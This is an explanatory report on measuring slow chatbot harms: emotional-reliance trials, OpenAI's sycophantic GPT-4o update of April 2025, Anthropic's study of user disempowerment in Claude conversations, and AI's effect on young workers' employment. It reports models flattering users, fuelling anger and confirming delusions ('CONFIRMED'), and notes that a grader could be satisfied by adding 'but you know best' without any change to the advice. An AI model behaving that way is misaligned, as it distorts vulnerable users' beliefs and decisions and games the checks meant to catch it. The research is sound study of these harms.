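OpenAI had studied people directly before it published the score. It ran a four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, a university research laboratory, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*).

The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI, and problematic use of it.

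Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it socially also tended to show more dependence and problematic use.

The researchers did not assign the amount of use at random, so this does not establish that heavy use harms people. Lonely people may simply talk to ChatGPT more. The randomised part of the trial could have shown which causes which, but it found no effect.

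The assigned conditions changed how the chatbot and its users behaved in conversation, but the researchers could not detect any resulting change in the users' lives. Replies that do better on OpenAI's score might likewise leave reliance about the same. However, the trial could easily have missed small effects. Each of the three modes had about 327 people, and by a rough calculation, a simple comparison of two groups that size will often miss a difference smaller than a fifth of a standard deviation. An effect that small could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

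In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that voice was associated with better wellbeing than text once they adjusted for how long people used the chatbot. But people chose how long to use it after being assigned voice or text, and the assignment may have influenced that choice. Adjusting for usage time therefore loses some of the protection that random assignment provides, so the unadjusted null result is safer to rely on.

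Phang and colleagues also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months, and collected 4,076 survey responses, which they linked to the users' accounts. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average over all users could hide harm to them. Almost nobody outside OpenAI could have done this study, because studying reliance mostly requires following the same people's use for months and asking them how they are.

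### What four weeks can reveal

The trial had no group that carried on as usual, so it could compare kinds of chatbot use but not use with non-use. A later experiment in France included such a control group. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked one group of adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group changed nothing. The first group became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

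The experiment had 12,365 participants, more than twelve times as many as the American trial. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that participants with chatbots rated their conversations as more pleasant, on average, than the control group did. A company that scored those conversations one at a time, or asked users whether they had enjoyed them, might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

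So four weeks can be long enough to detect a change in people, given a large sample and a proper control group. In the French study, the researchers told participants to have these conversations, so the result does not show what happens to people who choose to use chatbots. Other trials have found weaker effects. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment there with 296 new students. After two weeks, those who had texted a randomly chosen fellow student felt less lonely, while texting a supportive chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

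Four weeks is still a short time for a friendship to lapse, or for a teenager to grow up without much practice at awkward conversations. Such a trial also follows only the person who uses the chatbot, so it would miss effects on other people, such as a brother who no longer gets a call. Longer studies usually can't assign people at random. 404 Media reported on one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every quarter for a year and found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. According to Hedrih (2026), the results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek a chatbot's company and that this may later make them lonelier. If so, a four-week trial might cover only the beginning of this process.

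### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One month after OpenAI and MIT published their trial, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the update passed the company's checks.

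OpenAI had made several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of people who had the existing version, and the results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch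 process either.

The update had good scores and users had responded well to it, but a few experts were uneasy. The company released it because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The company admitted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

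User approval was a bad guide here because people liked the flattery that made the replies faulty. Anthropic later found a related pattern in a study of 1.5 million conversations, where users tended to approve of replies that risked disempowering them. Surveying more users will not correct for this if they all enjoy being flattered.

OpenAI's monitoring after release did work within days. The model's behaviour had changed sharply from one version to the next, so staff could compare the two and restore the earlier one. They would lack this advantage with a slower harm.

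After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The August 2026 release partly tested that promise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on simulated conversations about self-harm, significantly worse than its predecessor's 0.967. OpenAI released it anyway, after experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. OpenAI again gave more weight to evidence from live users than to a warning, but this time it was counting bad replies, which is a better measure than whether people liked the model.

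### Whether the score improved ChatGPT anyway

A flawed measure can still be useful if a company changes its product in response. The score gave OpenAI's engineers a specific target, and publishing it exposed a weakness in a model that millions of people had already used. The score also worked at least slightly against OpenAI's commercial interest, because the policy rewards a model for directing lonely users back to other people.

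The evidence that replies improved is fairly good, but estimates of how much they improved depend on who measured it and how. Failures on the automated test fell by 95% between August and October. OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its guide on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in recent real traffic. Clinicians who rated 507 replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o.

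The clinicians' figure is the most informative, because it comes from people with relevant training instead of a model applying company policy. It is also the smallest. Its baseline was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already reported in August that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The clinicians might have found an even smaller improvement over the August version of GPT-5. They may also have marked down replies for faults of tone or judgement that the policy allows. The rise from 0.507 to 0.976 probably overstates how much a psychologist would think the model had improved.

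OpenAI reported similar gains on the related problem of delusions, but there is some contrary evidence. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes outside tests in which researchers posed as disturbed users. When one character spoke of purifying himself and his wife with fire, the model did not at first challenge the idea.

None of these figures measures whether people became less reliant on ChatGPT after October 2025. OpenAI could have found out by giving the new version to a random half of its users a few weeks early, and surveying both groups about their friendships and loneliness just before the rest received it. It already runs experiments on live users, and it had used suitable questionnaires in the trial with MIT. The delay would have left some people with the worse model for longer, which is a real objection, but companies often release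 updates in stages anyway.

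## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

OpenAI's test for emotional reliance uses difficult conversations that the company selects or stages. Developers can also study ordinary use, because they hold the records of customers' conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai, from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

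Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had earlier helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which concerns humanity's influence over whole economies and states. The new study addresses the much narrower question of whether a conversation could leave one person with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values.

### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

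Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values.

One example in the study is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An AI model might lead them to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species, which would distort their beliefs. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest, but be pressured during the conversation, without noticing it, to put economic needs first, which would distort their value judgment. Or they might be short of time, ask the model to write their public comment, and submit one that does not express their real position, which would distort their action. The direction of the error doesn't matter, so persuading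 someone that worthless scrubland is precious would also count.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's deeper values are, so a reader usually can't tell whether the comment went against those values. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands the illness. That creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

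### How the researchers rated conversations they could not read

Anthropic studied the 1.5 million conversations using Clio, a tool in which AI models process the transcripts and people see only summaries of groups of similar conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from those summaries, describes Clio's safeguards. One model describes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, drops any group with too few conversations or users, and has another model grade each group's summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.

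A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three distortions in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic might count as mild, and confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them might count as severe. Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for example during a personal crisis.

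To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because random guesses on a four-level scale would land within one level more than half the time. With only one human rater, nobody can tell how often two people would have agreed. The 50 conversations also came from outside the main sample, from users who had shared them with Anthropic by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Privacy rules prevented anyone from checking the ratings on the main sample.

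### Rare cases and large numbers

Anthropic found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), compared with 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each distortion. Of the four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, severe vulnerability was the most common, at about 1 in 300.

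Sharma and colleagues point out that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. They use this figure to illustrate scale, and expect rates to differ substantially between companies because their models and users differ.

The rate is also uncertain. It corresponds to about 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations that passed the first filter. If Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just 1% of the filtered conversations as severe, mistakes could account for nearly the whole figure, and a check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out. In a separate check, the first filter made the opposite error, throwing out about 12% of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

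The differences between topics are more trustworthy because they are large. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

In the worrying conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing too readily, and it seldom invented falsehoods. Some users thought they were prophets, or that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Other users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages for them, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending each one. They usually accepted these scripts and came back for more.

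A test that grades single replies could catch the "CONFIRMED", because the fault is in the text. It would probably pass each of the romantic messages, since helping someone write to a person they like is fine. The messages become a concern only when a user has asked for fifty or a hundred of them and no longer writes any alone, which a grader can see only by reading the whole conversation.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, often by sending a message they regretted, and some wrote "It wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed distortion of value judgments. They regard all these figures as lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice have little reason to tell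 Claude.

### A rise from late 2024 to late 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not use them to study changes over a year. They instead sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The sample covered the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

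The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the models. It took several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. They also found that people had begun to discuss riskier topics, but this cannot fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within those topics.

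The mix of rated conversations may also have changed. Suppose users rate 100 conversations, of which 50 are complaints about broken code and 5 have disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20 and everything else stays the same, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to about 7%, although the number is still 5.

Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were vulnerable. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through repeated sessions with AI models, provides some support for this. Participants in every experimental group felt closer to the model and volunteered more information as the sessions went on. If Claude's users did the same, part of the rise could reflect greater openness about problems they already had. Greater openness could still lead to harm, because a person who confides more in a model gives it more chances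 to influence them.

Despite these doubts, the method has an advantage over OpenAI's test for emotional reliance, which is frequently revised. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to the whole year. Anthropic reports that sycophancy had been declining from one generation of its models to the next. But a model can improve on a test with fixed conversations while people bring it more personal problems and rely on its answers more. If the rise was real, tests of the model alone could have missed it.

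### Approval now and regret later

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three distortions. Developers still train models partly on what people prefer. They commonly build a preference model, which predicts which of two replies a person would like better, and reward the main model for replies that score well. If people like replies that weaken their judgment, training could produce more of them. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, had already shown that this danger exists in practice.

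High approval does not prove harm. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message and gets a good one has good reason to be pleased, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a lasting preference for deferring to others on some decisions. The ratings also apply to whole conversations. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves.

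The researchers then tested one of Anthropic's preference models directly. They used Claude to create 360 artificial conversations likely to draw a disempowering reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 32 possible replies to each. They used the preference model to select the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, these would have become more common among the selected replies as the sets grew.

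The share of disempowering replies hardly changed in either direction. So this preference model did not have the strong bias toward them that users' raw ratings might suggest, but it did little to discourage them either. The result is only approximate, because the AI grader that decided which replies were disempowering was inconsistent. It sometimes judged identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training a model to satisfy this grader might therefore teach it to add such phrases without changing its advice.

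Asking users for their opinion later, when they know how things turned out, would help only in some cases. When a conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their values, approval fell below average, though this is partly true by definition, since expressions of regret were among the signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. A man who sends his sister an angry message may know within the hour that it was a mistake, but if he comes to believe that she is spying on him, he may remain grateful to Claude for years. To detect the second kind of harm, a company has to check whether the belief is true, however satisfied the user is.

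### Follow-up studies and release tests

Anthropic soon used this kind of analysis in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept only one per user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back, compared with 9% when the user did not.

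The company turned these patterns into artificial conversations about relationships and used them to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as their own. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of this came from the new training data, because much else had changed between the models. As with OpenAI's test, some improvement was likely anyway, because the company had chosen conversations in which earlier models had failed.

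Still, Anthropic learned where to look from data on real use. Staff writing test prompts might never have guessed that spirituality was the worst topic, or that Claude gave in so often to a user who supplied a lot of one-sided detail about a partner.

Anthropic also used related measures in release testing. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, it scored whether the model supported users' autonomy, was sycophantic or encouraged delusions. The scores came from an automated audit in which another AI model plays the user in about 1,150 mostly handwritten scenarios and a judge model marks the results. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a similar audit and still has sections on misleading users and on the model's character.

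These scores cover some of the same ground as the study by Sharma and colleagues, but they mainly describe Claude's behaviour. The study's scales also cover the user, including how many decisions a person hands over and whether they can still get through a day without the chatbot. The audit can detect that a new model flatters people who think they are prophets, but not that more people have started to ask Claude before every decision.

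Anthropic accepts that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It also argues that changing the model will not be enough, because users often seek out the replies that weaken their judgment. It says people need to learn to recognise when they are doing this. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares an existing set of lessons on AI with the study's categories. The lessons matched the three distortions fairly well but offered much less on attachment and dependence. The paper acknowledges a risk of seeing matches in hindsight, because its author had read the study before making the comparison.

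### How far the method reaches

The researchers examined each conversation alone, which is the study's most serious limitation for detecting slow harms. A woman who asks Claude about her marriage in 200 separate chats appears in the data as 200 unconnected conversations, each of which might be rated mild. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to privacy restrictions. The obstacle seems to be more policy than technology, since Anthropic could tell which conversations came from the same user when it removed duplicates for its April study.

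The policy is reasonable because a file of everything a person has told a chatbot over three years would be much more sensitive than any one conversation. Even for summaries of unconnected conversations, *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, warns that identifying details could remain if several safeguards failed together, and that a summary could expose a whole community without naming anyone in it. One way around this is to ask users for consent. OpenAI linked survey answers to users' accounts in its research on emotional use of ChatGPT, and Anthropic proposes interviewing people some time after they have received guidance from Claude. But volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, since a user who addresses Claude as "Master" might not want to discuss it with a researcher.

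Anthropic could address other limits by changing the study's design, without following anyone for longer. The sample covers only Claude.ai's consumer service, so it provides little evidence about office work done through business accounts. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts and rating scales, so OpenAI or Google could run the same analysis on their own products, and Anthropic could adapt it for business customers who agree.

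Sharma and colleagues also chose a definition of disempowerment that leaves out most lost skills. They argue that people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation are not disempowered. They count a lost skill only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. This is reasonable for a study of personal autonomy, but it means the low rate for software development does not show that programmers are keeping their skills. A programmer who can no longer find bugs without Claude could have thousands of conversations that all rate as "none", and the first filter would remove most of them anyway.

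The definition might in principle cover an engineer who can no longer tell whether a bridge is safe, because that is a loss of accurate perception. But if Claude's calculations are correct, no transcript will contain a distorted belief. The loss would show only if someone asked the engineer to check a calculation without help.

The study also has no comparison group. A person who asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative might otherwise have asked a friend, and friends are often quick to take sides too. Transcripts cannot show whether Claude's answer was worse than a friend's would have been, or whether it changed the person's mind.

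A longer experiment can deal with this problem. In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Those given an AI had 12 sessions, and 84% of them completed every one. The researchers asked participants how much time they spent with others, how satisfying they found it, and whether they would rather take personal advice from an AI than from a human. The effect in the paper's title concerns conversations with other people, so Anthropic could not have found it in any number of Claude's transcripts.

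The experiment is better for comparing kinds of AI than for comparing AI with no AI. People in the group without AI only filled in surveys at the beginning and end, so they had neither a chatbot nor a regular task. A future study could give them an equally time-consuming task, such as writing in a diary.

Even a well-designed trial that lasted for years would miss some harms, because everyone in it would live in the same society. If employers hire fewer trainees because of AI, people in the control group will struggle to find work too, even if they have never used a chatbot. The difference between the two groups might be close to zero even though both were worse off. To detect a harm like that, researchers need to compare occupations, firms or countries, using records that no chatbot company holds.

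## Job losses in company usage data and in payroll records

AI companies test whether their models can do professional tasks, and some also study which tasks customers give the models, but neither activity counts jobs. Researchers need employment records for that, and payroll firms and government statisticians hold most of them.

### OpenAI's comparison with professionals

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval measures how well a model does paid work. In *GDPval*, the paper that introduced it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average.

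For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in that test, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Anthropic has replaced it several times since, so the score is now useful mainly as a baseline.

Patwardhan and colleagues have a good reason to test models' abilities directly. A technology can take decades to spread, so statistics on adoption or growth show its effects late. A test of what a model can do might give some warning before firms reorganise around it.

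The tasks in GDPval are much narrower than jobs. GDPval gives the model complete instructions and one attempt, whereas an accountant often has to work out what the client failed to mention. It also leaves out work that depends on talking to other people, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten know-how. As with the work benchmarks in Anthropic's system cards, a high score cannot show whether employers will cut staff. Forecasts based on what employers could do have been wrong before. Anthropic notes in one of its own studies that a prominent attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth a decade later.

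### From conversations to occupations

For its Economic Index, Anthropic matches people's conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, a US Labor Department database that breaks about 800 occupations down into tasks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that the January edition used an anonymised sample from 2 million conversations.

The Index also separates automation from augmentation, which Anthropic explains as the difference between delegating to Claude and collaborating with it. For example, pasting in a year of receipts and asking for finished accounts is automation, while asking Claude to talk through how to treat an unusual lease is augmentation.

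Whether Claude does a whole task or assists with it doesn't show whether a job has been lost. An accountant who collaborates with Claude all day might get through twice as much work, so that the firm no longer needs a trainee, yet all those conversations would count as assistance. A sole trader might have Claude do all the bookkeeping without ever having employed a bookkeeper. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Fortune (2025) that the purpose of the September 2025 edition was not to draw conclusions about AI's future impact on the labour market.

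### Looking for unemployment

In March 2026, Anthropic combined the Index with official employment statistics. Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026) described the result as an early-warning system for white-collar job losses.

Anthropic's economists first gave each occupation a score called observed exposure. They took the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and checked which of them people were already doing with Claude at work. They counted automated use in full and assisted use at half, and weighted each task by the time workers spend on it. In a made-up example, bookkeepers who spend 40% of their time on tasks that customers have automated and 20% on tasks where Claude only assists would have an exposure of 50%. Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

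The economists then used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey for measuring unemployment. They tested whether the gap in unemployment rates between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with zero exposure had changed since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general recession.

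Anthropic found a small increase in the gap that it could not distinguish from zero. It estimated that the method could detect a change of roughly 1 percentage point. A quarter of American workers is about 40 million people, so several hundred thousand of them could lose their jobs without the method detecting it. The method would also miss a rise in unemployment that AI caused equally for everyone, as would a trial whose control group lives in the same society.

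Anthropic also looked at hiring and found that people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower on average than in 2022, although this was barely statistically significant. It found no such fall for workers over 25. Some of the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university, so they would not count as unemployed.

### The chief executive's forecast

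These findings are much milder than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said in public. In May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this warning with an essay that McCrory published in July 2026. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, where unemployment had been 4.2% in June, and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

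Lichtenberg's headline goes too far. Amodei's five-year window runs until 2030, while McCrory was describing the present and the following year, so both could turn out to be right. Amodei's position has also shifted. In May 2026 he suggested that people would expand the 10% of a job that AI leaves them, but in June he suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

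Anthropic's commercial interest could push its research in either direction, because low estimates of job losses may reassure politicians and dramatic forecasts advertise how powerful the product is.

### Junior staff at Anthropic

In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues published *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's own workforce. According to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the study found that junior staff had fallen from 21% to 14% of the technical workforce since early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires.

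These figures are shares of a company that was growing quickly. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study at length, adds that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees. A company with those proportions that grew from 1,000 people to 3,000 would have gone from about 130 junior technical staff to about 235. So Anthropic probably employs more juniors than before, but far fewer than it would if it still hired in the old proportions.

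Nobody had to lose a job for this to happen, and most of the juniors Anthropic didn't hire presumably found work elsewhere, so the March method would not have detected it.

The study has a major advantage over the others because its researchers could ask the people who made the hiring decisions. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. But managers at an AI company may be unusually ready to attribute reduced hiring to AI, and few employers use it as heavily. By August, the company's staff were directing AI agents that worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

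Anthropic now tracks which of its jobs are at risk and moves people into new roles, but according to the study, none of the company's measures "directly address the slowdown in junior hires". If junior hiring also slows at other companies, they too could eventually have fewer experienced people.

### Payroll records

The best-known outside evidence comes from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025 version) uses ADP's anonymised monthly records for millions of workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, divides them into five groups, and follows employment in each group by age.

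Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to that of less exposed workers of the same age. The 16% measures the gap between the two groups, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. It comes from a statistical model that compares the groups within the same firm in the same month, so if a firm freezes all hiring because business is bad, the effect largely cancels out. Employment of the most exposed young workers had fallen by 6% since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had grown by 6% to 9%.

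The August 2026 version, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), extends the records to June 2026 and reports a gap of 19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%, because it uses a different, simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened.

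The researchers had another reason to change the headline figure. They had improved how they assigned workers to occupations, and *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to technical choices. Those estimates still pointed in the same direction, but the 16% figure was one of them, so it now looks less solid than in 2025.

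The fall came from firms hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs dropped at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% over the period, and even the most exposed occupations grew by about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread displacement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main results on a public dashboard.

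Brynjolfsson and colleagues used labels from the Economic Index to check which occupations were shrinking for young workers. Employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and the decline was about 10 percentage points steeper for each standard deviation of automation. Collaboration with Claude had no clear relationship with their employment. The distinction between automation and assistance is of little use to an economist studying a single firm, but it seems to be informative about whole occupations when combined with payroll records.

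### Graduates in a household survey

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in Current Population Survey data up to August 2026 and did not find it. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in education.

They concentrated on June, July and August, when new graduates look for their first jobs and their unemployment rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. If AI had closed off entry-level work, the summer of 2026 would be a likely time to see it. They compared that summer with the previous four years, and recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Graduate unemployment did not rise significantly in any of these comparisons.

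The official unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has not recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also counted people who said they wanted a job but were not searching. Including these "sidelined unemployed" added nearly 2 points to the rate, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

Both results can be true. Suppose a graduate cannot find work as a software developer and takes a job managing a restaurant. The payroll study counts one fewer young developer and, if the new employer is in the sample, one more worker in a less exposed occupation. The household survey counts this person as employed, so the unemployment rate is unchanged. Another graduate who gives up and starts a master's degree leaves Fairlie and Wu's sample.

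The two studies also cover different people. The payroll study includes workers without degrees, such as many in customer service, but only at firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout, which tend to be large. If small new companies are hiring the young people whom large ones turn away, the payroll study's estimate of job losses among young people will be too high.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll figures with the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, for 2022 to 2024. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agreed, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement came from education, health and public administration, and changes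 in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of it. I suspect the fall in white-collar hiring of young people is real, but the 19% figure is too high for the country as a whole.

### What a survey of 1,500 people would miss

Household surveys also have trouble detecting small changes. Suppose a statistics office surveys 1,500 young graduates one summer and a different 1,500 the next, choosing both groups at random. In the first group, 6%, or 90 people, are unemployed.

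Even if nothing changes in the country, the second survey will probably not find exactly 90, because it reaches different people. The typical size of this chance variation in the difference between the two rates, called the standard error, is

√(2 × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.0087, or 0.87 percentage points.

Researchers usually call a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Here, the measured change must be at least 1.96 × 0.87, or about 1.7 points. A true rise of exactly 1.7 points would pass this test only about half the time, because random error would put the measured rise below the threshold as often as above it.

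Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is called 80% statistical power. To reach it, the true rise would have to be (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.87, or about 2.4 points, which means 126 unemployed graduates instead of 90. (This assumes the same chance variation in both summers. Allowing for the higher rate in the second would make the figure slightly larger.) The survey would detect a true rise of 1 point only about one time in five. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require nearly 9,000 graduates each summer.

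Quite a large change in hiring could raise unemployment by only 1 point. In the payroll sample, the two most exposed groups of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25, so an 11% fall in employment there removes about six jobs for every 100 young workers. If five of those six people found other work, unemployment would rise by about 1 point, and this imaginary survey would usually miss it.

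Real surveys are more complicated. Fairlie and Wu could compare 2026 with several earlier years, which reduces the noise, but each comparison with another group adds some back. Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but much weaker evidence against a slow decline, which is the kind of harm this report is about.

### Tracing a lost job to AI

Even an exact count of missing jobs would not show why they were missing. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing is expensive. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back.

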